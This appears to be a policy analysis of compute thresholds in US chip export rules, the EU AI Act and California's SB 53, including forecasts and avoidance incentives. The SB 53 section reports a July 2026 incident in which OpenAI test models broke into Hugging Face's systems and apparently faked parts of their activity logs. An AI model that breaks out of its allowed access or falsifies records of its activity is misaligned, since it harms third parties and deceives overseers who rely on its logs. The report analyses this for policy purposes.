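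The new threshold applies to a data center instead of a chip, so it gives operators a reason to divide their facilities. The Bureau anticipated this and counts data centers as one if they are "linked", meaning that they share resources and work as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster nevertheless advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese companies from the rest. Three unconnected sites, each with 683 H800s, would all be under the limit. A developer would struggle to train one large model across them, but could easily use them for inference, because different users' questions do not depend on one another.

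TPP also still excludes memory bandwidth. A chip with the H20's specifications would use 15 percent as much of the allowance as an H200 but provide 83 percent as much bandwidth. It is too early to know whether anyone will exploit this. The Bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a license.

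### What a model from before 2022 would have predicted

An analyst trying to predict the effect of an interconnect limit in 2021 could have looked at Nvidia's previous two generations of data center chips, in which every speed had risen together.

| Chip | Year | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 2,000 | 300 | 900 |
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 |
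| H100 | 2022 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 2023 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2024 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |

A power law fitted to the V100 and A100 predicts a TPP of about 2,900 for a chip with a 400 GB/s interconnect. The H800 had 5.4 times that. Some of the error came from technical change, which can be measured with the H100 because Nvidia designed that chip for customers worldwide rather than to fit the export limits. The power law predicts a TPP of about 8,500 at the H100's 900 GB/s, and the H100 had 1.9 times that. The remaining factor of 2.9 came from Nvidia's decision to slow the H800's interconnect but not its processor. Two chips are too few to fit a reliable relation, but a longer series of earlier chips would also have underestimated the H800's TPP, because until 2022 no manufacturer had a reason to combine a fast processor with a slow interconnect.

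The 2023 rule broke the relation between processing and memory in the same way. An analyst using the V100 and A100 as a guide would have expected a chip with the H20's TPP of 2,368 to have a memory bandwidth of about 1,050 GB/s. The H20 had nearly four times that. The analyst would have been right about processing performance, which the Bureau limited, since the H20's processor is only slightly faster than that of the V100, a chip seven years older.

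A forecast of China's total computing power that removed the A100 and everything faster would also have gotten the timing wrong. It would have shown imports of advanced chips collapsing in late 2022, but Nvidia's sales to China held up for another year. Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* reports a significant decline in data center sales to China only for the quarter that ended in January 2024, and attributes it to the licensing requirements. China's share of the company's data center revenue fell from between 20 and 25 percent to around 5 percent. Even a correct forecast of imports would have missed the chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

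A structural model would have predicted the chip designs better. It would have assumed that a manufacturer wants to sell the most useful chip the law allows, and therefore cuts the restricted quantity to just under the limit and keeps the others as high as it can. The H800 and the H20 were both designed this way. To predict sales, the model would also have needed customers' expectations about future rules. Fortune notes that Chinese chip makers were already presenting their products as the safer choice in December 2023, because Washington might tighten the limits again. Washington did so 16 months later, hinted at a reversal within another four months, and in January 2026 opened the way for a chip with almost seven times the H20's TPP. Lucas thought that no model could predict how people respond to policy made in this way.

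## The European Union's 10^25 line and forecasts of how many models will cross it

Unlike the American export rules, which depend on specifications that chip makers publish, the European Union's AI Act depends on training compute, a figure that leading developers often keep secret. If training a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks, such as a large language model) took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which roughly means that it could cause serious harm across the EU.

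### What changes at 10^25 FLOP

The Act treats a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, any model whose compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP "shall be presumed" to have such capabilities. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a series for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimate that developers can usually tell whether a model will pass the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run begins.

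The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Open-source models lose the exemptions they would have below the threshold. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

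A developer above the threshold can rebut the presumption with evidence such as benchmark results or scaling laws, but its obligations continue while the Commission decides, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but it must first find the model and show that it qualifies. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A developer that trains at 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a good chance of avoiding the obligations.

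The most advanced models keep improving while the threshold stays at 10^25, so the presumption becomes less accurate every year even if nobody changes their behavior in response to it.

### Counting compute and modified models

The Act's preamble counts all computation intended to make a model more capable before deployment. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller body of data) and generating artificial training data, but not the inference that customers use later.

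Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report two estimates, so that a regulator can investigate if they disagree. One is based on chip-hours and the other on a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data.

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would come to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips had run at their full speed of 989 trillion operations a second. The two estimates agree if the chips ran at about 33 percent of that speed. The same rule of thumb based on parameters and tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The two models have similar test scores, but only Llama is above the threshold.

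In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on how it interprets these rules. They are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text, with some exceptions. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* also covers these fallback values.

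The one-third rule creates a second notch, and a modification below it can matter a great deal. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training took about 20 percent of the compute for DeepSeek's R1, a version of V3 that reasons at length before it answers. That equals 25 percent of the compute spent before post-training, so an outside company that made the same improvement to another developer's model would stay below one-third.

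### How Kumar and Manning forecast the count

The number of models above the threshold determines the Commission's workload. Kumar and Manning forecast the following totals of released models, with 90 percent intervals in parentheses.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
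| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecast assumes that computing power grows 4.1-fold a year, which is a weighted average of two estimates. Training compute grew 6.3-fold a year in the historical data, while a separate analysis of chip production and use predicted 3.4-fold growth. The lower figure has three times the weight of the higher one. The forecast also assumes that the share of computing power used to train released models falls from 40 to 30 percent in 2027.

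They divide this compute among models using the pattern that models ten times as large receive about ten times as much compute in total. In 2023, for example, models within one order of magnitude of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, accounted for 90 percent of training compute. They draw the largest run's share of the total, which had mostly varied between 10 and 50 percent, at random from a distribution centered on about 16 percent. The simulation then fills each size range with models until that range's compute is used up.

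A short calculation comes close to their results. Let s be the largest run's share. If model sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average model within one order of magnitude of the largest is 39 percent of its size. Dividing 90 percent of the compute among models of that average size gives 0.9 / (0.39 × s), or about 2.3/s models. The next order of magnitude down has a tenth of the compute for models a tenth as large, so it contains the same number. Hence

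new models above the threshold each year ≈ (2.3/s) × orders of magnitude from the threshold to the largest run.

With s at 16 percent, there are about 14 models in each order of magnitude of training compute, close to Kumar and Manning's median of 14 to 16. The largest run grows 4.1-fold a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, so each year about nine more models cross the line than the year before. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the number crossing each year rises from 22 in 2025 to 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

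### What the law could change in the forecast

Kumar and Manning's forecast holds several things fixed that the AI Act could change.

| Assumption | Possible response to the law | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Training gets 30 to 40 percent of AI compute | Developers substitute inference for training | Lower |
| Compute is divided among model sizes as in 2017–2023 | Developers shrink runs to stay below 10^25 FLOP | Lower |
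| The largest run takes about 16 percent of training compute | Smaller developers give up large runs, so the largest takes a greater share | Lower |
| Developers keep releasing their models | Developers keep some models in-house or out of the EU | Lower |
| Modified models do not count separately | Some companies that modify models become providers | Higher |
| The threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP | The Commission raises it | Lower |

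Suppose every developer planning a training run between 1 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP shrinks it to just below the threshold. That range covers 0.3 orders of magnitude, so the count would fall by four or five models a year, or about 18 by the end of 2028. The median forecast would drop from 165 to about 147, well inside the forecast's range. A test for bunching just below the threshold might detect this response, but it would not be apparent from the total count. Halving the share of compute that goes to training would have about the same effect on the count, because it would make every run half as large.

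Concentration of compute matters much more. If compliance costs drove out smaller developers and the largest training run's share of compute doubled to 32 percent, the number of models crossing the line in 2028 would fall from 48 to about 26. Historical data are of little help in predicting such a shift, because the share varied widely from year to year before there was any rule.

The available counts fit the forecast but test it only weakly. Kumar and Manning's model gives 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, close to the 24 in Epoch AI's data, but they had set the size of that year's largest model to the observed value. Their intervals also contain every count from 2020 to 2023, but Kumar and Manning used data from those years to choose the parameters. By April 2025, Epoch AI had counted about 30 models. At that pace of six more in three and a half months, the count would reach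 about 45 by the end of the year, which is the median forecast.

Public counts for 2026 are too inconsistent for a proper comparison. In April, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would soon pass the threshold, which is compatible with a median of 32 new models for the year, but also with a much higher or lower number.

### Whether to raise the threshold

The safety chapter of the Act's code of practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk obligations, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. This is compatible with a forecast of 77 models by the end of 2026, because one company can release several models. But 77 models would still be about two for each member of the evaluation unit.

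The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which does not require a new law, although the European Parliament and the member states can object. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Both are forms of technical drift, but better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while better hardware makes large runs cheaper and more common, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leading models. The article does not mention developers' responses to the threshold itself.

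France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to reduce the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre published the study by Erben and colleagues, which recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year but does not represent the Commission's position. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but as of April the Commission had not committed to a change. The EU did amend the Act in May 2026, but mainly to deal with problems such as missing technical standards, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Commission's FAQ still gives the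 threshold as 10^25 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues want the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, a threshold of 10^26 would cover 17 new models in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028, so it would meet that aim for about a year.

Both studies therefore consider a threshold set relative to the largest training run, for example at one-tenth of its size. The forecast suggests this would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But it would let one developer's decision change its competitors' obligations. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 10^26 would be covered. If a competitor then trained a model with 2 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26 and similar models would no longer be covered. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer might not publish.

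### Substitutes for training compute

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines ways to increase a model's capability without increasing its counted training compute. It estimates that using 2 to 3 orders of magnitude more inference compute reduces the training compute needed by about 2 orders of magnitude. For mathematics and coding, 5 to 6 orders of magnitude more inference reduces it by 3 to 4. These rates imply that each order of magnitude of inference replaces between 0.5 and 1 of training, the same range as in the studies behind Ord's formula. The paper cautions that the equivalence could vary by task.

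At the first rate, a developer could replace a training run of 10^26 FLOP with one of 10^24 and use 100 to 1,000 times as much computation per answer. If an ordinary answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, the extra inference would use up the savings after 0.5 to 5 billion answers. A popular chatbot could reach that number within days or weeks, so its developer would have little reason to make this trade just to avoid the threshold. The trade is much more attractive for a system that answers a small number of valuable or dangerous questions.

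Training a small model on a larger one's outputs (distillation) is a cheaper route for a product with many users. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to produce a trillion tokens of training data. Under the Act's preamble, that computation counts towards the small model's total. The larger model's own training may have taken fifty times as much. If the total leaves this out, the small model can benefit from a run far above the threshold while staying well below it. Counting all of that training, however, would put many small and harmless models above the threshold.

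A developer can also improve an existing model. Many open models are free to download, so a company that cannot afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP can build on one of those models. The one-third rule covers only the largest modifications, partly because the Commission did not want to burden the many companies that make small ones.

Developers use all of these methods for reasons unrelated to the law, so their spread is mainly technical drift. But Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of cumulative compute creates an incentive to design models that technically comply but defeat the definition's purpose. They suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. That would catch some false reports, but it would also flag any model whose developer had become more efficient, such as DeepSeek-V3.

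### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler propose that regulators use training compute only to decide which developers must notify them and evaluate their models. Regulators would then use the evaluation results to help decide which safeguards to require. The AI Act mostly works this way, although its cybersecurity requirements apply to any model above the threshold unless the developer rebuts the presumption.

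Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that such thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. She pointed out that small recent models often outperform much larger older ones because of better data, architectures and training methods, and that developers increasingly improve models after pre-training, through fine-tuning, tools and extra inference. Both objections concern technical drift, although a developer could also choose the post-training methods in response to a threshold. Her objection that FLOP counts are ambiguous, and that developers could exploit the ambiguity, concerns behavioral response. She also argued that scaling laws predict a model's loss much better than its specific abilities. This weakness in the original relation between compute and risk would exist even if technology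 stood still and nobody tried to avoid the rule.

Hooker's evidence is strongest on drift. She wrote before any developer had obligations under the EU threshold, so she could show that gaming was possible but not that it was happening. Heim and Koessler can reply that a filter doesn't need to be accurate if regulators correct its errors. The AI Act provides for such corrections by letting developers rebut the presumption and letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. The reply is stronger for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous ones below it, because developers have an incentive to report only the first kind of error.

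Moving the threshold cannot fully answer the objection about drift either. If efficiency gains are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, a regulator that wanted to keep covering models as capable as those that took 10^25 FLOP to train in late 2023 would have to lower the threshold to about 6 × 10^23 by late 2026, while the proposal by Erben, Heim and colleagues would raise it to 10^26. They use compute to find the leading models and give up on tracking a fixed level of danger. They also acknowledge that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened, which brings Heim closer to Hooker's position than he was in 2024.

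### Have developers responded?

There is little evidence that the EU threshold has changed what developers do, and the best-known examples have other explanations. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment there. Axios reported that the company's concern was data protection law. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in the EU the same month, even though the model's training compute was nearly four times the threshold. Meta's decision is evidence that European law can affect releases, but not that this threshold did.

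The Act's transition period gave developers two more years to comply for models released before August 2, 2025, so they had a reason to release early. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, so at least one leading developer did not think the extra time was worth releasing a major model a week earlier.

Kumar and Manning's suggestion that regulation could discourage releases and Erben and colleagues' warning about technical compliance are both conjecture. The French and German lobbying is better evidence that the threshold matters to companies, but companies can object to a rule and still train the models they had planned. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still apply to models that companies keep in-house. The European Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service it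 provides to others.

A change in the threshold would be a better test, as it was for American banks in 2018. If the EU raised it to 10^26 FLOP and developers who had stayed just below 10^25 then began to train larger models, that would probably mean the old threshold had been holding them back. But the largest training runs are growing anyway, and California already has a threshold at 10^26, so the result would be harder to interpret than it was for the banks.

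### Fewer published compute figures

In 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3's training compute, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. EU negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold only that December, so the threshold cannot be the reason for OpenAI's decision. Other developers still have the same reasons for secrecy. Erben and colleagues note that, of the companies that had recently released reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or how it allocated compute.

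The threshold could still make developers more secretive. A developer whose model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train has more to lose from publishing the figure than one whose model took 10^24, so the missing figures may be concentrated near the threshold, where forecasters most need them.

Kumar and Manning already had gaps in their data before the Act applied. They left 2024 out of their fit because the entries for that year were probably incomplete, so it rests on 296 models from 2017 to 2023, only four of which exceeded 10^25 FLOP. An update would cover more years but have fewer reliable figures for the largest models, because developers are publishing less.

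The Commission could compare the number of models just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold with the number just above it, which no outsider can do reliably. Developers of general-purpose models must record the computational resources they used and give that information to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules, if it asks. Some open-source models are exempt, but the duty otherwise applies on both sides of the threshold, and the guidelines generally treat models as general-purpose from 10^23 FLOP. The Commission would have to request the figures for models below the threshold, since their developers do not have to notify it.

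## California's 10^26 line and the powerful models trained below it

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. California's main AI safety law, SB 53, applies only to models above that threshold, so it does not count most of that year's Claude models as frontier models. Developers might be keeping their training runs small because of the law, or better methods might have made larger runs unnecessary.

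### Where the figure came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the figure in October 2023. It required developers to notify the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and to share the results of safety tests. Because the order counted integer operations, developers could not avoid the requirements by training with whole-number arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

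The order gave no reason for choosing 10^26, which was to apply only until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions. No publicly known model had reached that level, so nobody could have fitted a relation between compute and harm above it. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, used about half that much compute.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes his administration's wider effort to remove regulation it considered an obstacle to AI innovation. The figure lapsed because the whole order was revoked, not because anyone had shown that it was wrong.

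California state senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The second criterion would still have covered models that reached the same abilities with less compute as training became more efficient. Legislators later dropped it and required that the training compute also be worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. Supporters could then say that the bill would not affect startups.

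The $100 million cost test would have raised the compute threshold over time as computation became cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the price of computation halved, a developer could use 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP before the bill applied. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would also have let a state agency replace the compute figures by regulation from 2027.

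Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", and that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which uses the same 10^26 figure.

The legislature's reasons for SB 53 concerned which developers should bear the regulatory burden more than the point at which models become dangerous. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the bill as a light-touch approach to developers of the most powerful and expensive models. In the bill's findings, the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law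 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The definition, as the California Department of Technology reproduces it, includes operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Unlike the preamble to the EU's AI Act, it does not mention the computation used to generate artificial training data.

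A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| No training run above 10^26 FLOP | None |
| A run above 10^26, revenue up to $500 million | Publish basic facts about each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
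| A run above 10^26, revenue over $500 million | The same, plus publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use |

The committee added a revenue test of $100 million in July 2025 to avoid overburdening startups. Legislators raised it to $500 million in September, after industry objected. As a result, a company with $300 million in revenue faces only the lighter duties instead of the full ones. In the same round of changes, legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

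Most of the duties apply only to a frontier developer's frontier models. A company with one model above 10^26 FLOP must publish a safety framework for that model, but the law encourages, and does not require, it to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

### Who can change the definitions

An earlier version of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators removed this power in the September amendments. Instead, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature, which has to pass a new law to change them. The European Commission, by contrast, can change its threshold without a new law.

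The first review is due by January 1, 2027. If the legislature responded with an ordinary statute that year, it would take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, as the older estimates suggest, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 2^(24/9), or about 6.3, over those two years. Matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in January 2026 would then take about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

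The review is designed to deal with drift. The department must recommend definitions that reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and accepted standards. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definitions are and whether outsiders can verify them. Training compute is a simple measure that developers can estimate in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. The list does not include whether developers have changed their training because of the threshold.

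The department accepted public input only until June 1, 2026, before the year's two most relevant pieces of evidence emerged, an incident at OpenAI in July and McCandlish's statement in December.

### McCandlish's disclosure

McCandlish posted his statement on X on December 4. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. Some of the models trained below 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some used considerably less compute than that threshold. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms rather than more compute. He also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

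LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that McCandlish said in a follow-up that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, which the California definition also counts. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models to exceed 10^26 FLOP, and guessed that its Mythos and Fable models do.

The statement shows that a model can be at the frontier without meeting SB 53's definition of a "frontier model." It does not show that Anthropic is outside the law, because one sufficiently large training run makes the company a frontier developer, and its revenue is far above $500 million.

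Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other companies, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models that only the lower threshold would cover. He added that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single training runs.

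At the older rate of efficiency gains, matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when Biden signed his order, would have taken only 10^25 FLOP by April 2026. Anthropic's proposal would therefore roughly restore the capability level at which the original threshold applied. Staying at that level would require another tenfold cut within two and a half years, or sooner if McCandlish is right about the pace of research.

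### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP on November 30, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP to train. He argued that a threshold a hundred times lower would cover developers of much less capable systems, and that large companies could absorb the cost more easily than small ones.

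Sacks's figure and McCandlish's can both be right if they describe different models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 17 new models will pass 10^26 FLOP in 2026. With 14 to 16 models in each order of magnitude, the largest run would be slightly above 10^27 FLOP. Their forecast could be right about the compute used in the largest runs even though a developer can reach the frontier with less than a tenth as much. McCandlish's disclosure is stronger evidence against a capability-scaling model, which would have predicted that a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP would be well behind one trained with 10^27.

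That gap is hard to explain with ordinary progress alone. At the older rate of efficiency gains, a developer that needed a tenth of its competitors' compute would be 30 months ahead of them. Anthropic may have some lead, but it is more likely that efficiency has been improving faster than the older estimates suggest, or that few of the models competing with Claude were trained with as much as 10^27 FLOP.

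The objection about small companies depends on what happens to the revenue test. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 FLOP and kept the rest of SB 53, such a startup would have to publish basic facts about its models and report serious incidents, but the revenue test would exempt it from needing a safety framework. Anthropic's proposal concerns large developers, so it could exempt small ones altogether. Developers that sell in the EU already have obligations at 10^25 FLOP. Sacks has a stronger case against a federal law that applies the same duties to every developer above the threshold.

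### Why the Hugging Face incident was not reportable

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He meant the legal definition of a reportable incident, but others have attributed the exclusion to the compute threshold or an exemption for tests.

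SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the first three require actual harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights (its internal numbers) that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The possible causes it lists include cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The break-in resembled both, but no reports suggest that it caused harm near that scale. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the legislature's briefing for the August hearing from the Assembly Select Committee on Cybersecurity and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, likewise describes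 the duty as covering incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

This was deliberate. The September 2025 amendments narrowed certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, as part of the effort to meet opponents' concerns.

The fourth category requires no injury or damage. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That exclusion doesn't cover OpenAI's evaluation, which measured how well its models could hack and wasn't trying to make them deceive OpenAI, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as excluding this kind of evaluation. Mission Local reports that outside investigators found that the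 models had faked parts of their activity logs, which could count as deceiving the developer. It is debatable whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, but the fourth category is the most plausible route by which the incident could have been reportable.

Some of the confusion arises because one of the models was unreleased. SB 53 applies from the start of training and covers internal use, so being unreleased did not alone exempt the model. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public.

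McCandlish blamed the compute threshold. The duty to report covers only frontier models, so if both models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, OpenAI had no duty to report, regardless of what the models did. But he also said that Anthropic does not know other developers' compute figures. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that no frontier company met the law's "thresholds" when the law passed. She may have meant compute, although Mission Local took her to mean the level of threat that makes an incident reportable.

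The explanations lead to different remedies. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have made the break-in reportable under any category that requires harm, and broadening the definition of an incident would not have helped if the models were below the compute threshold. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That bill counted events that only raised the risk of critical harm, but it used the same 10^26 figure and added the cost test, so he is right only if at least one of the models was large enough.

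The harm requirement is the best-supported explanation because it follows from the text of the law and fits what the state's own officials said. Legislators wrote a definition that excluded this kind of event, and it would have excluded it even with the technology and incentives of 2025, so this explanation involves neither drift nor a response by developers.

State officials have since proposed changes to both parts of the law. A November report recommends broader incident reporting and baseline safety standards for all AI developers (summarized in Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on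 legislation after he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

### Response to the rule, or technical drift?

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has argued that developers already try to cut compute because it is expensive. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a developer that halves the compute for a 10^26 FLOP run saves $35 million. Complying with SB 53 probably costs far less, since the law mainly requires documents that large developers already had reason to prepare, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Developers would therefore look for more efficient methods even if California had no threshold.

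This argument explains why developers want efficiency, but not why their training runs stayed small. A developer that learns to get the same ability from half the compute can use the other half to train a more capable model, and the largest runs grew about fourfold a year while algorithms were improving. Anthropic might have had other uses for its chips, such as experiments or serving customers. Smaller models are also cheaper to run. These are ordinary business reasons to keep a training run small, but the threshold could still have made the difference if the decision was close.

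If it did, the effect should be concentrated just below 10^26, as it was for American banks just below $10 billion in assets. A developer that wants to train with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have to cut its compute by two-thirds to get under the threshold, and no developer would do that to avoid some paperwork. McCandlish remarked that some models used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP, which is hard to explain as an effort to avoid the threshold.

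The EU's duties are heavier than California's, so a company that shaped its training runs to avoid regulation would have more reason to stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP than below California's 10^26. Yet McCandlish expects a limit of 10^25 to bring more Claude models under regulation, which implies that some of them took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. This suggests that those models were not kept below California's threshold to avoid regulation.

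Anthropic's conduct also suggests drift rather than avoidance. A company that had kept its models below 10^26 to avoid the law would have little reason to disclose that they were below the line and ask for a lower threshold. But Anthropic already faces the European rules at 10^25 and might gain if smaller competitors had to bear similar costs, which weakens this evidence. The evidence also covers only one developer.

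The two explanations make different predictions, most of which nobody outside the companies can check yet.

| Evidence | If developers are responding to the threshold | If the cause is technical drift |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs near 10^26 FLOP | Too many just below, too few just above | No jump at 10^26 |
| Compute needed for a given ability | Falls mainly in models that would otherwise be just above 10^26 | Falls for models of all sizes |
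| Timing | Changes after developers learn of the rule | Follows the adoption of new methods |
| Where developers save | In computation the law counts, while uncounted computation grows | Wherever computation is expensive |
| If the threshold falls to 10^25 | Runs just above 10^26 become more common | No change at 10^26 |

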